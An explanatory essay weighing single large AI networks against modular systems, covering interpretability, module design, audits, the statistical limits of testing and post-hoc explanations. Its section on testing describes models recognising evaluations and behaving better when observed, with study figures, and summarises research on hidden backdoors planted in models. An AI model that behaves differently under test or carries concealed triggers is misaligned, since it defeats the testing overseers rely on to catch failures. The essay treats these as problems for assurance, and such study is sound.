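# Monolithic AI Models, Post-hoc Interpretability and the Case for Modular Systems

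## The argument and its terms

Most leading AI systems rely mainly on a single very large neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers automatically from examples. Developers usually train the network as a whole and study what it has learned only afterwards. Critics from software engineering, machine learning and AI safety argue that neither testing the finished network nor looking inside it can show that it is safe to rely on. They say developers should instead build AI from separately specified parts that people can check one at a time. Defenders of large networks reply that no system assembled from parts has matched them, that researchers are getting better at explaining them, and that modular systems fail in ways that single networks don't.

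The two sides often mean different things by "modular" and "interpretable", so this section defines the terms first. A driver-assistance system that monitors the road and brakes for obstacles can illustrate most of them.

### One network, trained as a whole

A *monolithic model* is one network, trained end to end, with no internal parts that anyone specified or can test separately. Suppose a car maker trains one network to turn camera images straight into braking commands. Part of the network may respond to pedestrians, but no engineer specified what that part should do, and nobody can take it out and test it alone. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are the usual real examples. In *Beyond Monolithic Models*, Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) use the term *entanglement* to mean that such a network encodes many concerns jointly, so a change to one disturbs others in ways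 that are hard to predict.

*End-to-end training* means adjusting all of a system's parameters together to improve its final output. In the car, each braking error sends corrections back through every layer of the network, and no layer has a target of its own. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) acknowledges that every learning step serves the final goal, that nobody has to invent side objectives for the parts, and that the results have been strong in many fields. But Glasmachers objects that engineers carefully divide a problem when they design a network, then ignore the division when they train it. To show the effect on training, he chained tiny identical networks, each of which only had to pass its input on unchanged. Training effort rose roughly tenfold with every link, and with five links, eight runs out of ten reached a limit of a billion gradient computations without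 success. Engineers now routinely train far larger networks end to end, so the experiment is poor evidence about scale. His other point, about what happens to the parts' intended roles, has held up better and is discussed below.

### Interpretability before and after training

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers used the word "interpretability" with no agreed meaning. He sorted its uses into transparency, which concerns how the model itself works, and post-hoc explanation, which extracts further information from a model that may stay opaque.

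He describes transparency at three levels. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree covers all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a single solution, but they had no such guarantee for deep networks at the time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by the same three properties and caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

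An *inherently interpretable model* is one its designers constrained in advance so that people can follow its actual computation. For the car, this could be a braking rule with four yes-or-no questions about distance and speed, which an engineer can trace by hand for any decision. *Post-hoc interpretability* covers every method that explains a model after training without constraining how it is built. A common one for images is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels whose change would most alter the output. For the monolithic braking network, it might highlight a cyclist. Lipton warned that such a map holds only locally, and that moving a single pixel can produce a very different one. Post-hoc methods put *fidelity* at risk, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, but they leave the model's predictive performance untouched.

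Lipton added two qualifications that later debate has often dropped. First, he called his division "not absolute", since some post-hoc work shares transparency's aim of finding out what particular parameters do. *Mechanistic interpretability*, which studies a trained network's internal activations and weights to find the mechanisms behind its behaviour, is work of this kind. "Post-hoc" therefore describes when the work happens, and its results need not be shallow. Second, he denied that any family of models is inherently interpretable. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

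### Modules and the interfaces between them

A *module* is a part of a system that has a stated job and interface and that people can test, replace and isolate independently of the other parts. An *interface* is the defined channel and message format through which modules affect one another. A modular version of the car might have an obstacle detector as one module, which takes in camera images and outputs a list of objects with their positions. That list is the detector's interface with the braking controller, which reads nothing else.

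The stated job matters as much as the boundary. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) separates a *statement specification*, what a task should accomplish, from a *solution specification*, how to check that a result accomplishes it. For the task "solve x³ − x = 0" the two coincide, because anyone can substitute the answer back into the equation. For the detector they differ. "Report every pedestrian within fifty metres" is easy to write, but no formula defines "pedestrian", and checking the result requires labelled scenes or a second sensor.

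Dividing a system into modules does not guarantee that the modules will be useful. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small indexing program, which takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line's words and lists the results alphabetically. The conventional design follows the flowchart, with one module each for reading, rotating, sorting and printing. All of them depend on how the lines are stored in memory, so a programmer who changes the storage format has to alter every module. Parnas's alternative gives storage its own module, and the other modules reach the text only through that module's functions, so the same change affects only one module. Under this principle, called *information hiding*, each module hides one difficult or changeable design decision from the others. The lesson also applies to AI,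 where diagrams of "perception", "planning" and "action" divide the system by processing step, as the conventional design does.

Where Parnas was concerned with what programmers need to know, Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, was concerned with how strongly the parts of any complex system act on each other. He called a system *nearly decomposable* when interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. With suitable units, the temperature of cubicle *i* changes as

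$$\frac{dT_i}{dt}=\sum_j r_{ij}\,(T_j-T_i),$$

where $r_{ij}$ measures how readily heat passes between cubicles *i* and *j*. It is large within a room, small across a room wall and zero where two cubicles share no wall. Group the cubicles by room, and the large coefficients fall into square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, with everything outside the blocks below some small number ε. After a few hours each room has settled to a temperature of its own, almost regardless of the others, and one thermometer per room describes the building. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

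Near decomposability comes in degrees, because how many systems qualify depends on how small one wants ε to be. Weak coupling between modules also adds up over time, so a leak that an hour-long test would miss can determine how the system behaves over a week.

Put together, Parnas and Simon yield three tests for whether a part is a module.

- *Specification.* Can someone state what the part should do, and test it against that statement with the rest of the system absent?
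- *Replacement.* Can someone swap in another part that meets the same statement and leave everything else alone?
- *Containment.* Does the part affect the rest only through its interface?

Information hiding is what makes replacement possible. Near-decomposability is the realistic form of containment, with a tolerance and a time span attached.

The reason for wanting modules is *compositionality*. Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security who spent his first twenty years of research on mathematical methods for proving software correct, informally defines this as understanding composite systems through "the meanings of their parts and the nature of the composition", without needing to look at the parts themselves. For example, if a car's detector lists every obstacle within fifty metres, and its controller stops the car in time for every obstacle on the list, we can conclude that the car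 stops for obstacles within fifty metres without examining how either part works. Boiten contrasts compositionality with emergence, and calls his informal definitions of the two "almost exact opposites". In a large neural network, an exact formula governs each artificial neuron, but the formulas and the wiring do little to explain what the network as a whole does.

Good boundaries do not guarantee compositionality by themselves. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes AI supply chains, in which different firms provide data, models and services, as substantially non-modular, because combining the components can create effects that none of them has alone. In the car, a detector that is a tenth of a second slow and a controller that assumes fresh data could each pass a bench test but cause a collision when used together.

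### Four hard cases

Real systems seldom sort themselves into monoliths and modules. Four designs that people readily call modular fare very differently on the tests.

| Part in question | Specification | Replacement | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert in a mixture of experts | No | No | In form only |
| A calculator that a language model calls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One of three prompted copies of a model | Loosely | Partly | For messages, not for shared faults |
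| One stage of a pipeline after joint training | Lapses unless retested | Unreliable | At run time, not during training |

A *mixture of experts* is a network in which a learned router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Developers normally train the router and all the experts together. Despite the name, nobody assigns each expert a subject, so testers have no specification to check it against. An engineer could replace an expert with another sub-network, but the router and later layers have adjusted to the original. Each expert affects the rest of the network through the numbers it adds to the layer's output, but nobody has specified what those numbers mean. Experiments on whether experts specialise cannot supply the missing specification, because they can only find what an expert learned to do in training. Some designs come closer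 to modularity. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that first train components separately on data from one domain or task and then optimise them jointly. Before the joint stage, a tester can at least check how well a medical component answers medical questions.

The calculator passes every test. Arithmetic specifies its job completely, any other correct calculator could replace it, and it affects the language model only through the number it returns. The language model gains none of these properties. It still determines when to call the calculator, what to enter and how to use the result, so it can go wrong even when the arithmetic is right. Only the calculator and its interface are modular, and the value of that depends on how much of the task the calculator handles. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*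 (2026) concludes that AI agents, systems that take actions through tools, are most trustworthy when the language model is only an orchestrator and independently verifiable tools ground its outputs. The same review describes a stronger arrangement in robots and drones, where a verified safety controller takes over as soon as a learned component leaves the range of conditions that engineers have validated. The controller limits what the learned component can do and, unlike the calculator, does not depend on being called.

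Three copies of one language model can be prompted so that one plans, one writes code and one reviews it. Feng and colleagues class such arrangements as text-level collaboration, since one model's output becomes another's input. Each prompt states a job, though in loose natural language, and a tester can run the reviewer alone on sample code. But the reviewer is still the entire model, so testing it is as hard as testing the monolith. Swapping one copy for a different model is mechanically easy, but whether the others still work well with it has to be found by trial. Containment is the most misleading of the three, because the copies exchange only text, which people can read and log, yet they share every weight. A blind spot in the planner is probably present in the reviewer too, even if no message passes between them. Simon's matrix would show little interaction between the copies and would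 not reveal the flaws they share.

In the last case, engineers build a pipeline out of proper modules and then train the stages together for better results. The diagram stays the same, but the stages are no longer guaranteed to do what their labels say, because joint training rewards only the final answer. As Glasmachers puts it, nothing enforces that a module learns to fulfil "its role and only that role". Corrections also pass across every boundary during training, so the stages influence each other in ways that are not specified in any interface.

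*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) measured how far modules' labels can drift from what the modules do. It studied neural module networks, which treat a sentence such as "all the dogs are black" as a small program: find the dogs, filter for the black ones, count both groups and compare. Each instruction is a learned module. The researchers trained the network on final answers alone, and its most flexible version judged sentences about pairs of images correctly 71.2% of the time. Experts then marked which objects each module should have picked out in 536 examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, the modules' agreement with those marks was 0.11, and the best attainable score was 0.89. In one example the network answered correctly although "find dogs" had missed a dog, because that module was doing part of the filtering. The researchers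 next trained the finding and filtering modules on their own tasks beforehand, used a simpler counting module, and hid from each module the words meant for others. Agreement rose to 0.47, and accuracy was 68.7%. Training modules on their own tasks clearly helps them keep to those tasks, but even with all three changes they reached only about half the attainable agreement.

There are many possible designs between a monolith and a fully specified assembly. Schuler and colleagues describe three, using the example of an office assistant that must obey a company's approval rules. If the rules are in the model's weights, a new rule may require retraining the model and retesting everything. If they are in prompts, an employee can edit the text but has no contract to check the edit against. In the design that Schuler and colleagues favour, the components exchange messages of a declared type and each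 boundary applies a numbered version of the rules, so a new rule requires a new version and tests at that boundary. This third design is a proposal, illustrated with a scenario. The comparison is still useful because it shifts attention from whether a system is modular to how much people must recheck after a change.

### Audits

That question matters most to people who did not build the system. An *audit* is an examination meant to give someone other than the developer grounds to trust or reject a system. Definitions differ mainly over how independent the auditor must be of the developer. *AI auditing* (2024) accepts a team inside the same company if it is adequately separate from the engineers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers the most capable systems, calls for outside auditors with deep access to non-public information.

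*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives the example of an audit by the news organisation ProPublica that revealed racial bias against defendants of colour in COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica's reporters compared scores with later records and did not need access to the tool's inner workings. The paper therefore distinguishes auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which makes a system's processes understandable to people. *AuditMAI* (2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant material for answering concrete questions. In the sense that matters for modular design, *auditability* is how far a system's design lets an audit reach justified conclusions at a feasible cost. Past records were enough to reveal bias in COMPAS, but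 they would have been much less useful for predicting how it would score a kind of defendant it had not scored before.

An audit also needs the right target. A *model* is the trained network, while a *system* is the model plus everything around it, including filters, tools and human operators. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI audits, found that many documents present measurements of the model as findings about the system. For instance, one audit of melanoma-classification systems reported only model-level measures such as sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model detects. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Advocates of modular AI have to be especially careful to avoid it, since evaluating components in isolation is central to their method.

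### The argument in five premises

The case for modular AI presented below is a reconstruction from several literatures. No single author sets out the whole case step by step, and many of the people who supply one premise would reject another.

1. Serious use needs evidence about cases that nobody has tried yet.
2. Testing the whole model cannot supply that evidence.
3. Inspecting the trained network afterwards cannot supply it either.
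4. People can check separately specified parts one by one and combine the results.
5. A system built from such parts can do the work well enough for people to use it.

If all five premises are true, developers of AI for serious uses should build it from modules. Premises 1 to 3 alone imply only that nobody should rely on a monolithic model for such uses.

Premise 1 rests on the difference between the conditions in which a model is tested and those in which it is used. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This matched the hospital's records, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If the hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of it, and the records contained no cases of asthma patients treated that way. The word "serious"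 limits the premise. Boiten himself exempts weather prediction, where people never expected certainty, and limited roles in which the surrounding system can reliably detect and manage errors.

The basic reason for premise 2 is that there are too many possible inputs to cover, and Boiten adds several obstacles specific to neural networks. Premise 3 is the most contested. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept the first two premises but draw the opposite conclusion, that researchers should investigate trained networks as biologists investigate organisms. They cite CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers could make it classify an apple as a phone by sticking the word "phone" on the apple, a weakness that no one would have foreseen from ordinary reliability testing. The researchers found neurons inside the network that respond both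 to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to explain and similar errors easy to predict.

Premise 4 describes ordinary practice in engineering but is still an ambition in AI. *Trust by design* (2026) states an especially demanding version, in which each run of a system and each argument for its correctness should have the same modular structure as the system. Its example is a company's refund department, which is much easier to specify than a conversation. Even Boiten presents premise 5 more as a hope than a finding, writing that hybrids of neural networks with explicit knowledge models or theorem provers "should be possible".

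The argument draws on several fields. The idea of verifying parts separately and relying on the results comes from software engineering, in work ranging from Parnas to Boiten. The distrust of after-the-fact explanations comes from interpretable machine learning, whose best-known advocate is Cynthia Rudin. Research on AI safety has produced modular designs for advanced systems, including those of Eric Drexler, the company Conjecture, Thomas Dietterich, and Quirke and colleagues. The demand that outsiders, as well as developers, should have grounds for trust comes from work on auditing. Research on systems of many models, including the work of Feng and colleagues, provides methods for joining learned components, mostly to improve performance and diversity.

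The argument as reconstructed also has two weaknesses. The first is that premises 2 and 3 address testing and inspection separately. A defender can grant both premises and still maintain that the two methods together are enough, since each discovery inside the network can help testers decide where to look next. The critics therefore need the stronger claim that no combination of the two is enough. The second weakness is in premise 4. If a module contains a large neural network, as the car's obstacle detector surely would, premises 2 and 3 apply to that module too. Dividing the system helps only if the learned part has become narrow enough to specify and test, or if something outside it can catch its mistakes.

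## What testing the finished system can show

A tester who samples a model's inputs at random learns about the inputs outside the sample, just as pollsters learn about millions of voters from a thousand interviews. Premise 2, that testing a whole model cannot supply evidence about cases nobody has tried, is therefore false if taken literally. The real dispute is over how much a tester can learn and whether the conditions for learning it hold.

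### Boiten's obstacles

Boiten gives four reasons why testing is inadequate for systems built on large neural networks. One is that they have too many possible inputs and internal states to test them all. A model that reads a thousand tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4699 possible inputs. Even an ordinary program that adds two 64-bit numbers has more input pairs than anyone could try, but programmers trust it because they can read the code and see that the same few instructions handle every pair.

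Another obstacle is randomness. Many models give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, so one correct answer shows that the model can answer correctly, but not that it usually will. This is the easiest of the four obstacles to deal with, because a tester can ask the question a hundred times and count the correct answers, though this takes more work.

Boiten's third point is that testers cannot test parts of a network separately if it has no components, so they also lose any efficiency gained by testing part by part. His fourth point is about coverage. When programmers test ordinary software, a tool can report which lines of code the tests ran. If no test ran the lines that handle leap years, the programmers know to test those next. In a standard neural network, nearly every weight takes part in every computation, so a single test "covers" almost everything and the coverage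 figure is useless. In a mixture of experts, testers could count which experts had run, but the experts have no specified jobs, so testers would learn little about what remained untested.

Whole-system testing covers only a tiny share of possible inputs, and in that sense Boiten is right to conclude that it is never "more than a drop in the ocean". But that share is the wrong measure of what testing can show. A poll of a thousand people is about as informative in a country of 300 million as in one of three million, because its value depends on the size of the sample and how the pollster chose it.

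Boiten's point about repairs is harder to answer. A programmer can correct a fault in one module of a well-divided program without changing the others. Retraining a network to correct one error can change its weights throughout and may introduce new errors unrelated to the old one. Boiten overstates the problem when he says that regression testing, which means running the old tests again after a change, is "not possible". Developers can still run the old tests, but they have no good reason to skip any of them or to assume that results from before the change still hold.

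### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it meets in use, and testers try it on *n* inputs that they pick independently from those same conditions. The chance of seeing no failures at all is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

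Three thousand trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most about one in a thousand. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. A service that answers a hundred million requests a day could meet the one-in-a-million bound and still fail a hundred times a day.

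The calculation still holds when the model's outputs are random, provided that each trial uses a fresh input. Running three thousand prompts a thousand times each produces three million answers but only three thousand independent samples of what users ask. The bound applies to the average failure rate, so a model can satisfy it while failing every time on one kind of request, if that kind is rare enough.

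Engineers met these limits in aircraft and reactor software long before large language models, and the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli described them in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A typical requirement for such software is a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested ten thousand copies at once.

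The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of a thousand aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers, because copies of a model are cheap to run. Testing a million copies at once would cut the NASA figure from 1.14 million years to about fourteen months. Butler and Finelli also found that testing takes far less time for systems that act rarely but run quickly. If a system handles one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years become 1.3. Statistical testing therefore suits a model that people consult only for occasional decisions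 much better than one that steers a vehicle. But somebody has to determine whether each output is right, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes longer than producing it. For legal advice or a long piece of code, judging millions of answers reliably would probably be the main expense.

Even when testers fix the faults they find, further gains in reliability take more and more testing. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

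They also asked what a clean record should lead an observer to believe. For someone who starts with no opinion about the software, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* after $t_0$ hours without failure is

$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without failing. Anyone who wants the same test to show an even chance of a million hours without failure must have expected close to a million before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such beliefs can be reasonable, but say they need their own scientific basis, such as a well-understood design.

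Having several programs vote might get round the limit, but the calculation behind it assumes that they fail independently. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs, independence implies that two of them fail together about three times in a trillion, and nobody has to test to that level to get the figure. Butler and Finelli argue that only infeasible amounts of testing could confirm the independence. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini partly explain this by noting that some inputs are hard for everybody. Language models trained on much the same text are likely to share difficulties too, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

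### When tests do not resemble use

The 3/*n* bound assumes that testers sample from the conditions of use. If some kinds of input are up to *w* times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use can be up to *w* times the rate in testing, and the bound weakens to 3*w*/*n*. If medical questions make up 1% of the tests but 20% of real requests, *w* is at least 20, and a bound of one in a million could take sixty million trials without a failure. If a kind of request never appears in the tests, no number of trials can bound its failure rate.

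Littlewood and Strigini already considered this a serious restriction for ordinary programs. They noted that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in the next. A flight controller's use is at least fairly stable, whereas people keep finding new uses for general-purpose models after release, and connecting a model to new tools changes the inputs it receives. Sometimes the decision to rely on a model itself changes the conditions, as it would have for the asthma patients in Lipton's pneumonia example.

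Attackers violate the assumption that inputs in use will resemble those in testing. A certain harmful prompt might turn up once in a billion random draws, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and publish it for others. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately search for such prompts, can show that weaknesses exist. But because the testers aren't sampling at random, a search that finds nothing can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

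### When the model can recognise a test

The bound also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen deliberately violated this assumption with software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned on full emissions controls only during them. A capable language model may learn to recognize tests from its training, without anyone writing a detector. This ability is called *evaluation awareness*.

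In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to judge which were tests. The score was the chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human baseline scored 0.92. The models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats, which is a concern because agents can do more damage.

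That study asked models directly, so it measured whether they can recognise tests, not whether they do so unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in 2025, comes closer to measuring unprompted recognition. An automated auditor, itself a language model, put Sonnet through many invented scenarios, and in about 13% of the transcripts Sonnet remarked that it might be in a test. It may have recognised more tests without saying so. When Anthropic suppressed internal activity that it associated with recognising tests, Sonnet misbehaved more often in some scenarios. Newer models have since replaced Sonnet 4.5 and the models in the earlier study, so these figures show that the problem is real but not how large it is now.

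A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *a* of the tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does, and let *q* be its failure rate the rest of the time. Testers see failures at the rate $(1-a)q$, so *n* clean trials establish only that

$$q \le \frac{3}{n(1-a)}.$$

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, testers need ten times as many trials for the same assurance. As *a*, the share of tests recognised, approaches 1, the bound disappears. This is a worst case, because a model may recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. But testers can't tell from clean transcripts whether the model is reliable or only careful while observed. Replaying records of real use makes tests harder to recognise, but it can't reproduce the live servers and people that an agent would act on.

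Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give a model hidden behaviour that no feasible amount of testing will reveal.

As of early December 2026, the assumptions behind the proof still stand, despite results from AI companies in late 2026. The result about testing needs only a secure digital signature scheme, which cryptographers can build on several different kinds of mathematics. A second construction hides the behaviour even from someone who can read all the weights of certain simple models. One version of it relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a faster quantum attack on lattices with special algebraic structure. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s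 Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without that structure. Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which the hidden-behaviour construction uses. The panel also mentions slightly faster ordinary attacks on structured lattices, which follow from OpenAI's refutation of a different conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that, according to US security agencies, AI firms' discoveries affect some cryptography now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat to it.

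The proof covers only a trainer with wide control over how the model is made. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on examples. This attacker can install a hidden trigger only if the training process learns the trigger's rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same process and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was learnable, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. This result helps an ordinary tester little, because Kaneko's defender already has examples of the trigger, and Kaneko separates reconstructing a trigger from detecting that one exists.

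### Replies on behalf of testing

Defenders can point out that, by the same formula, a few thousand well-chosen trials bound the rate of common failures, which is enough for many jobs. If people check a model's translations anyway, an error rate below one in a thousand may be all they need. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar allowance for robotic surgery, because human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients, and it might operate where no surgeon can. A failed test also proves that a fault exists, whatever the statistics.

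Monitoring a system in use avoids both of the broken assumptions, because the inputs come from real use and there is no test for the model to recognise. It also produces evidence quickly. A service with a million requests a day accumulates three million trials in three days. But someone has to notice the failures, and a medical summary that leaves out an allergy may be harder to spot than a program that crashes. Users also bear the risk while the evidence builds up, which is tolerable for small errors but not for catastrophic ones. American telephone switches, which contained complex software, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. That record came from very many copies in operation, and it ended with a large outage in January 1990.

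AI developers also replace or retrain their models often, and each change puts the old record in doubt. Littlewood and Strigini observed that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, so confidence in a repair requires another long run without failures. A developer might instead cite its history with earlier models. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion who has seen *n* successes in *n* projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n*+1)/(*n*+2). Ten safe models in a row would leave a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh falls short, assuming it resembles the old ones in whatever made them safe.

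People also trust human experts on far less evidence than this. Nobody requires a surgeon to complete three million successful operations, and surgeons can behave better when an examiner is watching. Demanding near-certainty would therefore rule out human work too. But a surgeon's record isn't the only evidence. Everyone has long experience of how people fail, and surgeons share a training and a biology that make one surgeon fairly predictable from others. In the terms of the Bayesian argument, patients begin with strong, well-founded prior beliefs. A fault in a widely used model also reaches every hospital that uses it, whereas one surgeon's bad habit affects only that surgeon's patients.

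The last reply is that conventional software is rarely verified in full either. This is true, and it is the subject of the two papers from 1993. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most demanding class of safety software, yet acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. So the limits on testing are not unique to neural networks. Conventional engineers, however, can add other evidence from simple designs, small changes to trusted products, and proofs. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it, an option that developers of monolithic models have mostly given up. But Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining several kinds of evidence raised confidence only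 modestly. They hoped that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but wrote in 1993 that proofs could not yet do so for any problem.

### The version of premise 2 that survives

The critics can defend a claim about rare failures and changed conditions. If testers can run and judge n trials, testing a whole model can't by itself show that serious failures are rarer than about three in n. It also can't give a failure rate for kinds of input that the tests leave out, or for a model that may recognise tests and act differently in them. A hospital can test whether a model misfiles one letter in a thousand. To know whether the model will ever give a fatal instruction, across millions of patients and after the next update, it also needs evidence from another source. That evidence could come from a design that limits what the model can do, or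 from knowledge of what happens inside the model, including whether it is treating the situation as a test.

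## Explanations made after training and whether they are faithful

A bank cannot test its credit model on every possible applicant, but if it could learn the model's reasons and they were sound, it would have grounds for trusting decisions the model has not yet made. According to Premise 3, studying a finished model cannot supply such grounds. Critics first argued this about models that classify or score, which give one short answer to each input. Rudin (2018) gives the best-known version in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, where a *black box* is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

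### Why a simpler explanation is wrong somewhere

Most of the methods Rudin criticises build a simpler model to imitate the black box. LIME, one of the most popular, makes many altered copies of an input, records how the black box classifies each one, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For a refused loan, the weights might show that the applicant's debt counted most.

A simple model that matched a black box on every input could replace it. If no simple model does, every simple explanation differs from the black box on some inputs, and someone reading the explanation of one decision can't be sure that the two agree there. Rudin concludes that this reader can't fully trust the explanation, and so can't use it as grounds for trusting the black box.

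Most of this argument follows from the definitions, but the claim that users can't tell where the explanation is wrong is open to dispute. An explanation that imitates the black box makes its own prediction, so a user can compare the two predictions and will notice any mismatch. Errors stay hidden when both models give the same answer for different reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data she has studied, so an explanation could imitate the model quite well by using race. A black defendant would then read that the model rated him high-risk because of his race, when the model had never used it.

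The argument also applies only to explanations that imitate the model. A *counterfactual explanation*, such as "You would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt", can be exactly true, and anyone with access to the model can check it by entering the lower debt. Rudin objects that such explanations are incomplete, because several different changes might reverse the refusal and the lender doesn't know which would be easiest for the applicant.

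### What 90% agreement can hide

Rudin points out that an explanation which agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. How much this matters depends on where the errors fall. Suppose a bank's model approves 900 of 1,000 applications and refuses 100. One explanation disagrees with the model on 90 of the approvals and 10 of the refusals. Another predicts that the model approves everyone, so it is wrong about all 100 refusals. Both agree with the model 90% of the time, but the second is useless to the applicants who were refused. Actual agreement may be lower than 90%. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites a comparison of popular methods in which the best only approached 85%.

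How often an explanation agrees with the model is also different from how often it is right. If the bank's model is right about 90% of applicants, an explanation that agrees with it 90% of the time could be right about anywhere from 80% to 100% of them. If every disagreement falls on one of the model's mistakes, the explanation is right about every applicant, and the bank should use it instead of the model.

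Developers measure how well an explanation agrees with its model by sampling inputs, so the result, like any other test result, doesn't show whether the two agree on new kinds of input. An explanation built only from a model's inputs and outputs can therefore suggest where to test next, but it can't show how the model will behave on inputs unlike those already tested. This is the strongest support Rudin's argument gives to premise 3.

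### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the American reoffending tool. Its score draws on more than 130 factors, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. She compares it with this complete model:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
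- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, describe how it works. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

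$$\frac{\text{training cases misclassified}}{\text{all training cases}}+\lambda K,$$

where *K* is the number of rules and λ is the penalty for each. With λ at 0.005, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point to earn its place.

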